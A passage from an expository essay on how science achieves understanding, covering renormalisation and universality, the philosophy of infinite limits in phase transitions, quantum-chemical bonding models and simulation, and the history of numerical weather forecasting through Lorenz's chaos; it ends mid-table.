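A clear fluid turns milky near its critical point because variations in its density scatter light, as Marian Smoluchowski and Albert Einstein explained in the early twentieth century. Close to the critical temperature $T_c$, droplets of liquid contain bubbles of vapour, which contain smaller droplets, and so on down to the scale of molecules. The typical size of the largest such regions, called the correlation length, grows without limit as the temperature approaches $T_c$. Mean-field theory replaces each molecule's neighbours with an average, which poorly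 describes what surrounds a molecule in such a fluid.

### The renormalisation group

Leo Kadanoff proposed a way to handle all these sizes in the 1960s, and Kenneth Wilson turned it into a full theory in 1971. The renormalisation group, as physicists call it, replaces one difficult calculation by many repetitions of an easier one:

1. Divide the grid into blocks, for example of three by three spins, and replace each block by one spin that points the way most of its members do. A grid of 81 spins becomes a grid of nine.
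2. Rescale the picture, so that the new spins are as far apart as the old ones were.
3. Find the new values $K'$ and $h'$ that give the block spins the right probabilities.
4. Repeat the procedure on the new grid.

For a one-dimensional chain without a field, anyone can do the calculation exactly. It is simplest to treat each pair of spins as a block and let one of the two represent it, which amounts to removing every second spin. A removed spin $\sigma$ sits between two neighbours, $a$ and $b$, and contributes a factor $e^{K\sigma(a+b)}$ to the probability. Adding the cases $\sigma = +1$ and $\sigma = -1$ gives $2\cosh 2K$ if $a$ and $b$ are aligned and 2 if they are opposed. Alignment is therefore favoured by a factor of $\cosh 2K$. A direct coupling $K'$ between $a$ and $b$ would favour it by $e^{2K'}$, so the two descriptions agree if $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$. Another way to write this is

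$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2$$

This has a simple meaning, because $\tanh K$ is the correlation between neighbouring spins in a long chain. The correlation between spins two sites apart is its square, and those spins are neighbours once the ones between them are gone. Starting from $K = 1$, the coupling weakens quickly:

| Step | Original sites between neighbours | $\tanh K$ | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
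| 0 | 1 | 0.762 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.580 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.336 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.113 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Spins 16 sites apart hardly affect each other. A colder chain takes more steps to reach this point. At a third of the temperature, $K$ starts at 3 and falls to about 0.92 after six steps. A fixed point is a value of $K$ that a step leaves unchanged. The chain has only two, $K = 0$ and infinite $K$, which corresponds to absolute zero. At any temperature above absolute zero, repeated steps move $K$ towards 0, where the spins are independent, so there is no such temperature at which the chain starts to magnetise as a whole.

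In two dimensions a removed spin has four neighbours instead of two, and removing it creates new couplings, for example along diagonals. Physicists then have to track several couplings at once and usually have to approximate. The extra neighbours also make a third fixed point possible. On a square grid, the spins become independent at large scales if $K$ starts below about 0.44 and line up if it starts above. A grid that starts exactly at this critical value moves towards the third fixed point, where the pattern of up and down spins has the same statistics at every scale.

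### Which details matter

Suppose a system starts close to this third fixed point. If each block is $\ell$ spins wide, a step multiplies a quantity's small departure from its fixed-point value by $\ell^{y}$, for some number $y$. Physicists call the quantity relevant if $y$ is positive, because the departure grows with every step, and irrelevant if $y$ is negative, because the departure shrinks and eventually makes no difference.

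The Ising model has two relevant quantities, the distance from the critical temperature and the magnetic field. In two dimensions the first has $y_t = 1$ and the second $y_h = 15/8$. With blocks three spins wide, each step multiplies the temperature difference by 3 and the field by about 7.8. Because both grids describe the same magnet, the magnetisation calculated from either must agree. In $d$ dimensions this requires

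$$\beta = \frac{d - y_h}{y_t}$$

For the two-dimensional model the formula gives $(2 - 15/8)/1 = 1/8$, which is Yang's result. The same two numbers determine the other standard exponents.

Most other details are irrelevant in this technical sense. In Batterman's example, one can gradually add a coupling between second-nearest neighbours until it is as strong as the coupling between nearest neighbours. This changes the critical temperature, but repeated steps remove the difference between the original and altered magnets at large scales, so both have the same exponents. All systems that move towards the same fixed point form a universality class. Members of a class have the same number of dimensions, and their order parameters, the quantities that vanish at the critical point, have the same symmetry. Systems in the Ising class have short-range forces and an order parameter that is a single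 number, such as a density difference. The class can therefore include both fluids and magnets with only two preferred directions.

Measured exponents do not always identify the class. Batterman puts superfluid helium with ordinary fluids because its exponent of 0.359 agrees with theirs within experimental error. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* puts it in a different class. That is the better choice because superfluid helium's order parameter is a wave function, which takes two numbers to describe at each point.

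The renormalisation group does well on the irrelevance test because it shows which details do not matter and why. It also lets physicists predict the exponents of a fluid nobody has measured. It does not give them a fluid's critical temperature, which depends on molecular details that do not affect the exponents. That temperature is 31°C for carbon dioxide and 374°C for water.

Franklin (2018) argues that the block method fails to explain universality and that only a second version, based on fields, succeeds. In that version, physicists start by describing a material with an order parameter that varies smoothly through space, then remove its variations in order of size, beginning with the finest. Describing both fluids and magnets this way makes them easier to compare, since blocks of spins on a grid have no exact counterpart in a real liquid. The block calculation still shows clearly how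 a detail can become irrelevant.

### Does the explanation need infinity?

At a 1937 meeting in Amsterdam to mark the centenary of van der Waals's birth, physicists disagreed about whether statistical mechanics could account for a sharp phase transition. Hendrik Kramers, who was chairing, put the question to a vote, which was a tie according to the story Kadanoff heard.

Physicists calculate the properties of an Ising magnet from a sum over all arrangements of its spins. Each term varies smoothly with temperature, so any finite sum of them does too. A finite magnet's properties therefore change very steeply at $T_c$, but without a true break. To get a sharp transition, theorists let the number of spins grow without limit, as Boltzmann's successors did with the number of molecules in a gas.

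In *Emergence, Singularities, and Symmetry Breaking*, Batterman (2009) argues that such mathematical breaks are crucial for understanding some large-scale features of the world. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) quotes his later clarification that the explanation requires mathematical infinities, although no real system has to be infinite. If he is right, a theory that describes only finite collections of atoms lacks something the explanation needs.

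Jeremy Butterfield, the philosopher who wrote *Less is Different*, disagrees. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011) apply that paper's argument to phase transitions in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*. They argue that the sharp transition is emergent, meaning novel and robust, yet one can deduce it from the rules for the parts after taking the limit. Finite systems already show a weaker version, the steep change, and they regard only this version as physically real.

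Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, separates two things that the word "limit" can mean. One is a value that the properties of larger and larger finite systems approach, and the other is an actual infinite system. He illustrates this with the curve

$$f_n(x) = \left(\frac{x}{L}\right)^{2n}$$

For $n = 1$ this is an ordinary parabola. For $n = 50$ it is about 0.00003 at $x = 0.9L$ and almost 14,000 at $x = 1.1L$, so it looks like a vertical wall. Each of these curves is smooth, and only their limit has a jump. Someone can use the jump as an approximation without believing in an object with infinite $n$. Norton adds that the block procedure works only on finite systems, because for infinitely many spins the sum over arrangements is either zero or infinite. He concludes that the renormalisation group gives a deductive explanation of the kind Hempel described. *Explaining universality*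 also argues that infinite systems are dispensable here.

Norton and Butterfield have the stronger case about deduction. The formula for the one-dimensional chain came from the algebra of a single spin between two neighbours, and a finite chain is enough to derive it. Experiments on small samples also show rounded transitions, as Norton notes, quoting the physicist Michael Fisher, and a theory that treated those samples as truly infinite would predict their behaviour incorrectly.

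But a deduction is possible only once someone knows what to deduce and which variables to use. Morita (2026), in *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity*, contrasts critical points with the ideal gas law, which also holds for many substances. Physicists derive the gas law from a model that ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them, which removes the differences between gases at the start. Near a critical point the forces are essential, and physicists have to find out through the calculation which differences disappear. Morita sees this as a reason to speak of emergence. One can accept the contrast and still agree with Norton that the result is a deduction.

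### Where the method works, and a case that remains open

The method depends on features that magnets have and many other systems may lack. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, who hope to adapt the method to neural networks, stress two of these features in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026). One is a natural scale that separates fine details from coarse ones, which in a magnet is distance. The other is locality, meaning that parts mainly affect nearby parts. Locality makes blocks of neighbouring spins sensible units and keeps the couplings between blocks mostly short-ranged. If every spin affected every other equally, there would be no reason to group particular spins together, but mean-field theory would already work well because an average over very many neighbours is reliable.

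The Ising model is convenient in other ways too. Every site obeys the same rule with the same $K$, so a few numbers describe the whole grid. Near $T_c$, there is no special length between the grid spacing and the correlation length, so the same step works repeatedly.

The copper-oxide superconductors show that a short list of rules can be far from an explanation. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alexander Müller discovered these materials, which carry current without resistance at much higher temperatures than the metals that the 1957 theory explained. Theorists often study them with the Hubbard model, whose rules are nearly as brief as Ising's. Electrons hop between neighbouring sites of a grid, and two electrons on the same site repel each other. Physicists still disagree about why electrons in these materials form the pairs that superconductivity requires, and about how much of this the Hubbard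 model can explain.

Experiments are still revising basic parts of the account of high-temperature superconductivity. Below a certain temperature, many copper oxides lose some of the energy levels normally available to their electrons, an effect called the pseudogap. McRae's *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (2026) reports evidence that the pseudogap may not help superconductivity form, because the two appear to compete. The Simons Foundation's *Quantum Tug-of-War Limits Higher-Temperature Superconductivity* (2026) also attributes the difficulty of achieving superconductivity at higher temperatures to a competing state of matter.

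*A layer-number perspective on high-temperature superconductivity in the BSCCO family* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews a group of these materials built from layers of copper and oxygen. The highest temperature at which they superconduct rises steadily from compounds with one layer in each repeating unit to those with three, and nobody has established why. The coupling between layers, the distribution of charge among them and the strength of the interactions between electrons may all contribute. Researchers can put the crystal under pressure, but this changes several of these quantities at once, so they cannot easily tell which matter.

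## Chemistry: known quantum laws and the concept of the bond

In 1916 the chemist Gilbert Lewis proposed that a bond is a pair of electrons shared by two atoms. The idea worked for a wide range of substances, but nobody could explain why two neutral atoms attract each other so strongly. Quantum mechanics supplied the missing laws in 1925 and 1926. Dirac said in 1929 that physicists now had the laws for all of chemistry, but that the exact equations were much too complicated to solve.

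Many people quote only the part about the laws, but Dirac went on to call for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex atomic systems "without too much computation". In *Simulation vs. Understanding* (2020), the theoretical chemists Hoffmann and Malrieu consider the shortened quotation unfair because it makes Dirac look arrogant when he had foreseen the problem.

The equations are hard to solve even for helium, which has only two electrons. Removing one of them takes 24.46 electronvolts (eV). A simple approximation gave 20 eV, as Park (2009) recounts in *Between Accuracy and Manageability*. In 1928 Egil Hylleraas, working on an electric desk calculator, reached 24.35 eV. He later came within 0.0016 eV of the measured value by including the distance between the two electrons in his formula. But the number of terms in such a formula grows very quickly with the number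 of electrons. Even in the early 1960s, nobody had made the method work for an atom with more than three electrons, and a benzene molecule has 42.

### The hydrogen molecule

Walter Heitler and Fritz London gave the first quantum explanation of a bond in 1927. They began with two hydrogen atoms far apart, with electron 1 at nucleus $a$ and electron 2 at nucleus $b$. The wave function of the pair, whose square gives the probability of finding the electrons in particular places, is then the product $\psi_a(1)\,\psi_b(2)$ of two known functions. If the atoms move closer and the product stays the same, they hardly attract each other. Electrons are indistinguishable, however, so the arrangement with the two electrons swapped is equally good. Heitler and London therefore added it:

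$$\Psi \propto \psi_a(1)\,\psi_b(2) + \psi_a(2)\,\psi_b(1)$$

Squaring this sum produces a term that a single product lacks, and this term makes the electrons more likely to be between the nuclei. The energy falls and the atoms bind. With a minus sign instead of a plus, the atoms repel each other.

The table shows the binding energy, the energy needed to pull the two atoms apart. Several values come from the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Valence-Bond Theory of the Hydrogen Molecule*.

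| What the calculation includes | Binding energy (eV) |
|---|---|
| Each electron assigned to one nucleus | Less than 0.5 |
| Both assignments (Heitler and London, 1927) | 3.16 |
| Also lets the electron clouds contract (Wang, 1928) | About 3.8 |
| Also a small share of states with both electrons on one atom (Weinbaum, 1933) | 4.02 |
| A formula with 13 adjustable terms (James and Coolidge, 1933) | Within 0.03 of experiment |
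| Measured | 4.75 |

Swapping the electrons accounts for about two thirds of the bond, and the next two improvements also have a clear physical meaning. The 13 terms that Hubert James and Albert Coolidge used do not have such a meaning individually, but their result is by far the most accurate. *The Physical Origin of Covalent Bonding* (2014) describes it as the culmination of this early work. An accurate energy did not end the argument about why the atoms bind. Fifty years after Heitler and London's paper, *Impact of the Heitler–London hydrogen molecule paper on chemistry* still compared several physical interpretations of the bond.

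### Two pictures of the same molecule

Linus Pauling built a general theory of molecules, called valence bond theory, on Heitler and London's work. In this theory, each bond is a pair of electrons between two particular atoms, as Lewis had proposed. If no single diagram of bonds fits a molecule, the theory describes the molecule as a mixture of several. Robert Mulliken and Friedrich Hund developed a rival theory, called molecular orbital theory. An orbital is a wave function for one electron, and in their theory it can spread over the whole molecule. Electrons fill the orbitals from the lowest energy upwards, with at most two in each.

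*Valence Bond Theory, Its History, Fundamentals, and Applications* (Shaik and Hiberty, 2004) describes how chemists first preferred Pauling's valence bond theory, largely because it matched the diagrams they already drew. Mulliken, who helped develop the rival molecular orbital theory, admitted that orbitals departed from "chemical ideology". By the 1960s most chemists had switched to molecular orbital theory. One reason was oxygen, which is weakly magnetic because two of its electrons are unpaired. Filling the molecular orbitals in order immediately shows these unpaired electrons, whereas Pauling's usual method pairs all the electrons.

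John Slater and others pointed out in the 1930s that the two methods give the same answer if carried far enough, so Laplace's demon would have no reason to choose between them. Chemists had to choose because they could only carry the methods as far as rough versions, which led them to expect different things. The historian Kostas Gavroglu writes that for the people who established quantum chemistry, "escaping the thought forms of the physicists" was a strategic choice, though not always a conscious one.

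### Benzene in Hückel's method

Benzene is a ring of six carbon atoms, each with one hydrogen attached. Chemists traditionally drew it with three double bonds, but it reacts much less readily than ordinary molecules with double bonds. In 1931 the physicist Erich Hückel explained this with a simplified model that included only six of benzene's 42 electrons, one from each carbon, in orbitals that extend above and below the ring.

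Two numbers describe these electrons. An electron confined to one carbon has energy $\alpha$, and $\beta$ measures the effect of letting it spread to a neighbouring carbon. Since $\beta$ is negative, adding it lowers the energy. The method has no separate term for the repulsion between electrons. If $c_j$ is the size of an electron's wave at carbon $j$, its energy $E$ must satisfy

$$E\,c_j = \alpha\,c_j + \beta\,(c_{j-1} + c_{j+1})$$

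In an isolated double bond, each carbon has only one such neighbour, and the equation gives two possible energies, $\alpha+\beta$ and $\alpha-\beta$. Both electrons have the lower energy, $\alpha+\beta$, for a total of $2\alpha + 2\beta$. Three separate double bonds therefore have an energy of $6\alpha + 6\beta$.

On a ring of $N$ carbons, a wave has to join up with itself, so a whole number $k$ of wavelengths must fit around the ring. The allowed energies are

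$$E_k = \alpha + 2\beta\cos\frac{2\pi k}{N}$$

For benzene, $k=0$ gives $\alpha+2\beta$. The waves with $k=1$ and $k=-1$, which run around the ring in opposite directions, both give $\alpha+\beta$. These three orbitals have room for all six electrons:

$$2(\alpha+2\beta) + 4(\alpha+\beta) = 6\alpha + 8\beta$$

Benzene is therefore more stable than three separate double bonds by twice the size of $\beta$.

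The same reasoning gives a rule for other rings. The lowest wave is single, but the ones above it come in pairs of equal energy, because each can run in either direction. (In a ring with an even number of carbons, the highest wave is also single, but it stays empty.) Two electrons fill the lowest orbital, and each pair of orbitals above it takes four. A ring therefore has a complete set with 2, 6, 10 or, in general, $4n+2$ electrons, and chemists expect such rings to be unusually stable. William Doering put the rule in this form in 1951.

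Cyclobutadiene, a ring of four carbons, has only four of these electrons. Two go into the lowest orbital, at $\alpha+2\beta$, and the other two half-fill a pair of orbitals at $\alpha$. The total is $4\alpha+4\beta$, the same as for two separate double bonds, so sharing the electrons around a square ring does not lower their energy.

To use the rule, a chemist only has to count electrons. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ don't matter, and neither do the other electrons as long as they hold the ring together. The rule therefore does well on the foresight and irrelevance tests. It also predicts the effects of changing a molecule. Adding an electron to a ring of five carbons, or removing one from a ring of seven, leaves six electrons in the ring, so both resulting ions should be stable. Experiments on such ions in the 1950s and 1960s agreed with the rule and persuaded most organic chemists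 that orbitals were the better picture.

The simple form of Pauling's theory wrongly predicted that cyclobutadiene would be stabilised at least as much as benzene, but Shaik and Hiberty argue that this error does not refute valence bond theory as a whole. George Wheland had suggested early on that including states with both electrons of a bond on one atom would probably correct the prediction. David Craig also showed that even the simple form correctly identifies cyclobutadiene's lowest-energy state, which Hückel's method does not. Hückel therefore succeeded because he had found variables in which the effect of the ring's shape was easy to see, not because he solved the equation more accurately.

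### The Woodward–Hoffmann rules

In 1965 Robert Woodward and Roald Hoffmann, who later co-wrote *Simulation vs. Understanding*, used equally rough orbitals to predict the outcomes of reactions. In one such reaction, a chain of four carbons closes into a ring. To form the new bond, the two ends of the chain have to twist, either in the same direction or in opposite directions. Which way they twist determines which side of the ring the atoms attached to the ends finish on, so the two kinds of twist can produce different substances.

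Woodward and Hoffmann looked at the highest-energy orbital that contains electrons. This orbital is a wave with positive and negative parts, and a bond forms when parts with the same sign meet. In the four-carbon chain, the upper sides of the two ends have opposite signs, so the ends must turn in the same direction for the upper side of one to meet the lower side of the other. In a six-carbon chain, the upper sides have the same sign, so the ends must turn in opposite directions. Light moves an electron into the next orbital up, where the sign relation between the ends is reversed, so the ends of the four-carbon chain turn in opposite directions and those of the six-carbon chain turn in the same direction.

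| Electrons in the chain | Ends turn when heated | Ends turn under light |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | In the same direction | In opposite directions |
| 6 | In opposite directions | In the same direction |
| 8 | In the same direction | In opposite directions |

The rules explained results that had puzzled chemists and predicted new ones. Rolf Huisgen's group confirmed the prediction for heated chains with eight electrons in 1967. Hoffmann's calculated energies were crude, but this mattered little because the pattern of signs depends on symmetry and the number of electrons. The rules apply only to reactions in which the bonds change together in a single step, and they do not predict how fast a reaction goes.

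### Hoffmann and Malrieu on simulation

Computers later made accurate calculations routine for many molecules. Density functional theory, a widely used method, works with the overall density of the electrons and so avoids a wave function for all of them at once. Hoffmann and Malrieu worry that chemists now value such numbers more than explanations. They picture the subject as a triangle with theory, simulation and understanding at its corners and experiment all around it. In this picture, simulation supplies numbers, and people need theory to turn them into understanding.

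Hoffmann offers two practical tests of understanding. One is whether a chemist can name the physical effects behind a measurement and roughly estimate the size of each. The other is whether the chemist can qualitatively predict the result of a reliable calculation before running it. Suppose a researcher has calculated how unevenly charge is distributed in a molecule, and a colleague asks whether replacing a hydrogen atom with a particular group would make the distribution more uneven. Hoffmann and Malrieu argue that a researcher who has to go back to the computer for the answer does not understand the molecule.

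More accurate calculations can make chemical concepts harder to apply. Mulliken remarked that as calculations improved, the concepts tended to "vanish into thin air". A simple calculation uses the approximation that electrons occupy a definite set of orbitals, and chemists can reason about which ones are full. A more accurate calculation mixes many such arrangements, sometimes millions, so it no longer assigns the electrons to particular orbitals.

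Malrieu's work on magnetism shows how a theorist can recover a concept from such a calculation. Simple models of magnets take the coupling between neighbouring spins as given. Malrieu wanted to calculate it for molecules with two copper ions, each with one unpaired electron. Hoffmann and Malrieu recount that a model with only these two electrons in two orbitals gave 10–20% of the measured value. Letting the other electrons respond in the ways that theory suggested raised this to about two thirds. Malrieu's group then added another class of electron arrangements, which their theory predicted would make no difference, and recovered almost all of the rest.

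The calculation now gave the right number, but nobody knew why. The group eventually found that their original orbitals kept the two electrons too close to the copper ions. When an electron jumps between an ion and the atoms around it, the other electrons adjust, which makes further jumps easier. The two-electron model kept its form, with corrected parameter values, much as the description of a magnet keeps its form after physicists remove half the spins from it. The same explanation applied to chains of carbon atoms, where standard calculations had exaggerated the difference between single and double bonds.

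Hoffmann's group used chemical intuition to propose structures for silane, a compound of silicon and hydrogen, under very high pressure. Chris Pickard and Richard Needs then found a more stable structure with a program that tries random arrangements of atoms. In every later case where the group's structure differed from the one found by such programs, the programs' structure was more stable. Hoffmann now uses these programs too, and looks for ideas that connect their results.

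For example, calculations predict that sodium and chlorine under high pressure form strange compounds such as NaCl₃. Hoffmann suggests thinking of NaCl₃ as ordinary salt mixed with chlorine molecules. Each chloride ion joins a chlorine molecule to form a three-atom chain, a type of ion chemists already know. This makes the structure intelligible, but Hoffmann admits that he cannot tell from this picture whether NaCl₄ would be stable. He therefore only partly understands these compounds, if the test of understanding is predicting a calculation's result in advance.

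Hoffmann and Malrieu therefore propose that theorists alternate between simulation and theory, guessing each result before computing it and investigating every wrong guess. They also want theorists to look for principles that connect whole families of molecules, and funders to encourage this. They expect science to divide into "fact-seekers", who are satisfied with reliable predictions, and "gnosticians", who still want to know why.

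### Understanding as control

Lenhard (2005), in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, sees simulation as the source of a new kind of understanding. In 1990 Uzi Landman's group used well-known physical laws to simulate the atoms of a nickel tip approaching a gold surface. To the group's amazement, gold atoms jumped across to the tip, and when the tip pulled back it drew out a gold wire a few atoms thick. Microscope experiments confirmed the effect some years later. The wire followed from the laws, but nobody could trace how, an obstacle Lenhard calls a complexity barrier.

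He argues that researchers can get around the barrier by experimenting on the simulation. Landman also simulated a lubricant between two sliding surfaces. In a very narrow gap, its long molecules settled into ordered layers and friction rose. When the researchers made the gap's width oscillate, the layers broke up and friction fell. Varying a model like this gives people a feeling for its behaviour and lets them control it, even if its inner workings remain opaque. Lenhard considers this a pragmatic form of understanding, which is what engineers need to build devices. He accepts that explanations from theory are better where they exist, and that simulations still need checking against the real world.

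Control of this kind meets the intervention test and part of the design test. But the lubricant is a weaker example of opaque control than Lenhard suggests. The researchers learned from the simulation that ordered layers accompany high friction, and anyone who knows this can guess that shaking the layers apart will help. That is a small theory in coarse variables. The gold wire fits his account better because the researchers could not foresee the result.

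### Machine-learned energy models

Neural networks have sharpened the dispute. Developers train a network on energies from quantum calculations, and it then estimates the energy of a new arrangement of atoms in a tiny fraction of the time those calculations take. Hoffmann and Malrieu expected chemists would eventually solve Schrödinger's equation only to produce training data, and much of the field has moved in that direction. In 2025 Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, which contains more than 100 million density functional calculations for training such models. In the same year Microsoft researchers took a different approach with Skala, a network that supplies only the part of density functional theory for which nobody has an exact usable formula.

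Anatole von Lilienfeld, whom Hoffmann and Malrieu quote, has a good reply to the charge that machine-learning models explain nothing. He argues that the best conventional solutions of the equations do not offer much more insight. Mulliken's complaint, which was about conventional calculations, supports this. Fast models also suit Hoffmann's own method, because they let a chemist check many more guesses in a day.

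Machine learning can suggest new concepts. Tim Mueller, Eric Johlin and Jeffrey Grossman used it to find which structures trap electric charge in a form of silicon. It pointed to places where one hydrogen atom is bound to two silicon atoms, which they had not considered likely. Hoffmann and Malrieu praise this result, but they found only one other such case in their search of the literature.

Conventional calculations still have an advantage when chemists want to explain a result. Malrieu could add or remove a class of electron arrangements and see how much of the copper coupling depended on it, because each class had a physical meaning. A network that predicts an energy directly from the positions of the atoms contains no such classes. Chemists can change the molecule and see how the energy changes, but to learn which electron behaviour is responsible, they have to return to quantum theory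 or find out what the network's internal quantities represent.

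## Weather: from a failed first calculation to reliable forecasts

Chemists made progress by choosing approximations that kept the effects they wanted to explain. Meteorologists began doing the same after a calculation that left out very little gave an absurd answer.

In 1904 the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes described the air at each place by seven quantities: pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the three components of the wind. He matched them with seven equations from the physics of fluids and heat, so in principle anyone who measured today's air could calculate tomorrow's weather. The meteorologist Peter Lynch notes in *The Origins of Computer Weather Prediction and Climate Modeling* that Bjerknes should have used an equation for the conservation of water instead of the second law of thermodynamics. Bjerknes saw no practical way to solve the equations, but the English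 scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to do it by hand.

### Richardson's calculation

Richardson did most of the work in France between 1916 and 1918, while serving as an ambulance driver. He divided the air over central Europe into five layers, each split into squares about 200 km wide, and filled in observations from a day in May 1910. He could then use the values in neighbouring squares to calculate how fast each quantity was changing. He spent about two years working out just 20 numbers for two points in Germany, using a slide rule and 23 computing forms and doing every calculation twice.

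In his 1922 book, Richardson reported that by his calculation the pressure at the ground near Munich should have risen by 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours, but it had hardly changed. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,000 hPa, and meteorologists call a storm a "bomb" if its pressure falls by 24 hPa in a day. The rise Richardson calculated was 24 times as fast as that.

Surface pressure measures the weight of the air overhead, so it rises when more air flows into a column than flows out. In the real atmosphere, these flows almost cancel. Lynch's chapter *Richardson's forecast* explains that the net change is typically about a hundredth of what the separate flows would cause, so a small error in the wind can produce an error in pressure larger than the real change. Suppose someone overestimates the wind entering one side of a column 200 km wide by one metre per second at every height.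 Over six hours, this adds a slab of air 21.6 km thick that does not exist. The column's calculated weight rises by almost 11%, and the calculated surface pressure rises by about 108 hPa.

Max Margules had pointed out this danger in 1904 and concluded that forecasting was immoral and damaging to a meteorologist's character. Richardson used the method Margules had warned against. He blamed the result on errors in the wind data, an explanation Lynch considers correct but incomplete. Even if Richardson had adjusted the winds so that no column gained air at the start, large pressure changes would soon have appeared, because his winds and pressures were inconsistent with each other.

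Air tends to move from high pressure to low, but the Earth's rotation deflects it sideways. In large weather systems the two effects nearly balance, and the wind blows roughly along lines of equal pressure. Air that is out of balance sloshes back and forth in gravity waves, the fastest of which travel at about 300 metres per second. These waves are weak in the real atmosphere, but the errors in Richardson's data introduced very strong ones into his calculation. He then multiplied the rate of change at a single moment by six hours, which is far longer than such a wave keeps pushing the pressure in one direction.

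In *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction*, Lynch tested this explanation by repeating the forecast on a computer, first with Richardson's data and then with the same data after a mathematical filter had removed the fast oscillations.

| Height (km) | Richardson's change in six hours (hPa) | Lynch, same data | Lynch, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 145.1 | 145.4 | −0.9 |
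| 2.0 | 126.5 | 124.5 | −3.1 |
| 4.2 | 103.2 | 102.1 | −3.0 |
| 7.2 | 77.0 | 76.7 | −2.6 |
| 11.8 | 48.3 | 48.5 | −0.2 |

Richardson's arithmetic was therefore sound, and his equations gave a reasonable answer when given balanced data. He did not fully understand how closely wind and pressure stay in balance, much as Bohr and Landau did not know a basic fact about superconductors.

### Charney's simplified equations

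In 1946 the mathematician John von Neumann started a project in Princeton to forecast the weather by computer. His group faced two obstacles. Nobody could measure the winds well enough to calculate the net flow into a column of air. The calculation also had to advance in time steps shorter than the fastest wave takes to cross from one grid point to the next, or small errors would grow until they ruined it. With gravity waves in the equations, this meant steps of 15 minutes or less, and nearly 100 steps for a one-day forecast.

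Jule Charney, who led the project's meteorologists, removed both obstacles in 1948. He estimated the size of each term in the equations for large weather systems and simplified them so that gravity waves were no longer a possible solution. The simplest version treats the atmosphere as a single layer:

$$\frac{D}{Dt}(\zeta + f) = 0$$

Here $\zeta$ is the vorticity, which measures how fast the air spins relative to the ground, and $f$ is the spin it has because the Earth rotates. $D/Dt$ is the rate of change for a moving parcel of air, so the equation means that each parcel keeps its total spin. In the northern hemisphere, $f$ increases towards the pole, so air that drifts north must lose some of its spin relative to the ground. It starts to turn clockwise, which brings it back south, where it regains the spin and turns north again. A person can thus see, without calculating anything, why westerly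 winds meander in long waves.

This model calculates the wind from a single quantity, the height at which the pressure has fallen to 500 hPa. Wind and pressure therefore always match, so errors in the data cannot set off gravity waves. Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950) wrote in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* that the model was also preferable because the fuller equations would have obscured the conservation of spin and made the results "extremely difficult to analyse and interpret".

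They ran the model on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, using grid points 736 km apart. Time steps of three hours worked as well as steps of one hour. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so they only just kept up with the weather. They made four forecasts from observations in January and February 1949. The forecast for 5 January was poor throughout and moved a deep storm over the United States much too slowly. The forecasts for 30 and 31 January correctly predicted several large changes, including a shift of the winds over the North Sea and western Europe. The fourth was hard to judge because the main changes took place over or near oceans, where there were few observations.

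The model's simplicity helped the group explain its errors. Since each parcel keeps its total spin, the highest and lowest values on the map should never change. Any change in the computed forecast therefore came from the coarse grid, while any change in the observed weather came from processes the model left out. The main omission was that storms can draw energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, which a single layer cannot represent. Charney and colleagues then sketched a model that included this effect, the next in a "hierarchy of models".

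Adding the missing physics did not immediately improve forecasts. In their early years, models with several layers did consistently worse than the single-layer model, and Lynch reports that US forecasters used the single-layer model when regular operations began in 1958. *Before 1955* dates the first routine computer forecasts to May 1955 and adds that human forecasters remained more accurate for well over a decade.

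Leaving out gravity waves was useful but not permanently necessary. Charney and colleagues already suspected that the fuller equations would work with short enough time steps and produce only small oscillations around a correct forecast. By 1966, meteorologists had faster computers and had learned to balance the starting data. The German and US weather services then returned to equations close to Richardson's, and US forecasts improved immediately. Meteorologists had learned from the theory of balance which part of Richardson's calculation to correct.

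### Lorenz and the limits of prediction

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, repeated part of a computer simulation of a simple atmosphere. He typed in 0.506 from an earlier printout, but the computer had stored the number as 0.506127. The new run followed the old one at first, but after about two simulated months they no longer resembled each other.

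Lorenz found the same behaviour in a much simpler system, which he described in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963). Three equations represent a layer of fluid heated from below:

$$\dot{x} = 10(y-x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28-z) - y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The dots stand for rates of change. The variable $x$ measures how fast the fluid turns over, $y$ the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and $z$ how far the vertical temperature profile has departed from its original even gradient. These equations contain no randomness, yet their solutions never settle down or repeat. Two solutions that start almost identically separate, on average exponentially, until they are no more alike than two picked at random. Someone who knew the laws and parameters completely would still need to know the current state with unlimited precision to predict the distant future.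 They would also have to compute every step on the way, a difficulty that also arises with cellular automata. But almost every solution eventually has the same long-run averages, so climate can be predictable even where the weather on a particular day is not.

Exponential growth alone does not set a fixed limit on forecasts. Suppose that errors double every two days. A starting state measured 100 times more accurately gives forecasters the time it takes an error to grow a hundredfold:

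$$2 \times \log_2 100 \approx 13.3 \text{ days}$$

Another hundredfold improvement would buy another 13 days, and so on without end.

In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz argued that successive improvements extend forecasts by less and less. A cloud can change completely within an hour, whereas a large storm takes days, so errors grow fastest at small scales. Once a forecast has the clouds wrong, the errors spread to the larger weather systems around them, and then to still larger ones.

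In many turbulent flows, the difference in wind speed between two points grows as the cube root of the distance $L$ between them. Dividing distance by speed gives the rough time an error takes to spread from eddies of size $L$ to eddies twice as large:

$$T \propto \frac{L}{L^{1/3}} = L^{2/3}$$

Each halving of $L$ shortens this time to 63% of its previous value. If an error needs 24 hours to spread from eddies 400 km wide to eddies 800 km wide, better observations of the smaller eddies bring the following gains:

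| Size of eddies in which errors start | Extra hours from this step | Total gain in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 400 km | – | 0 |
| 200 km | 15.1 | 15.1 |
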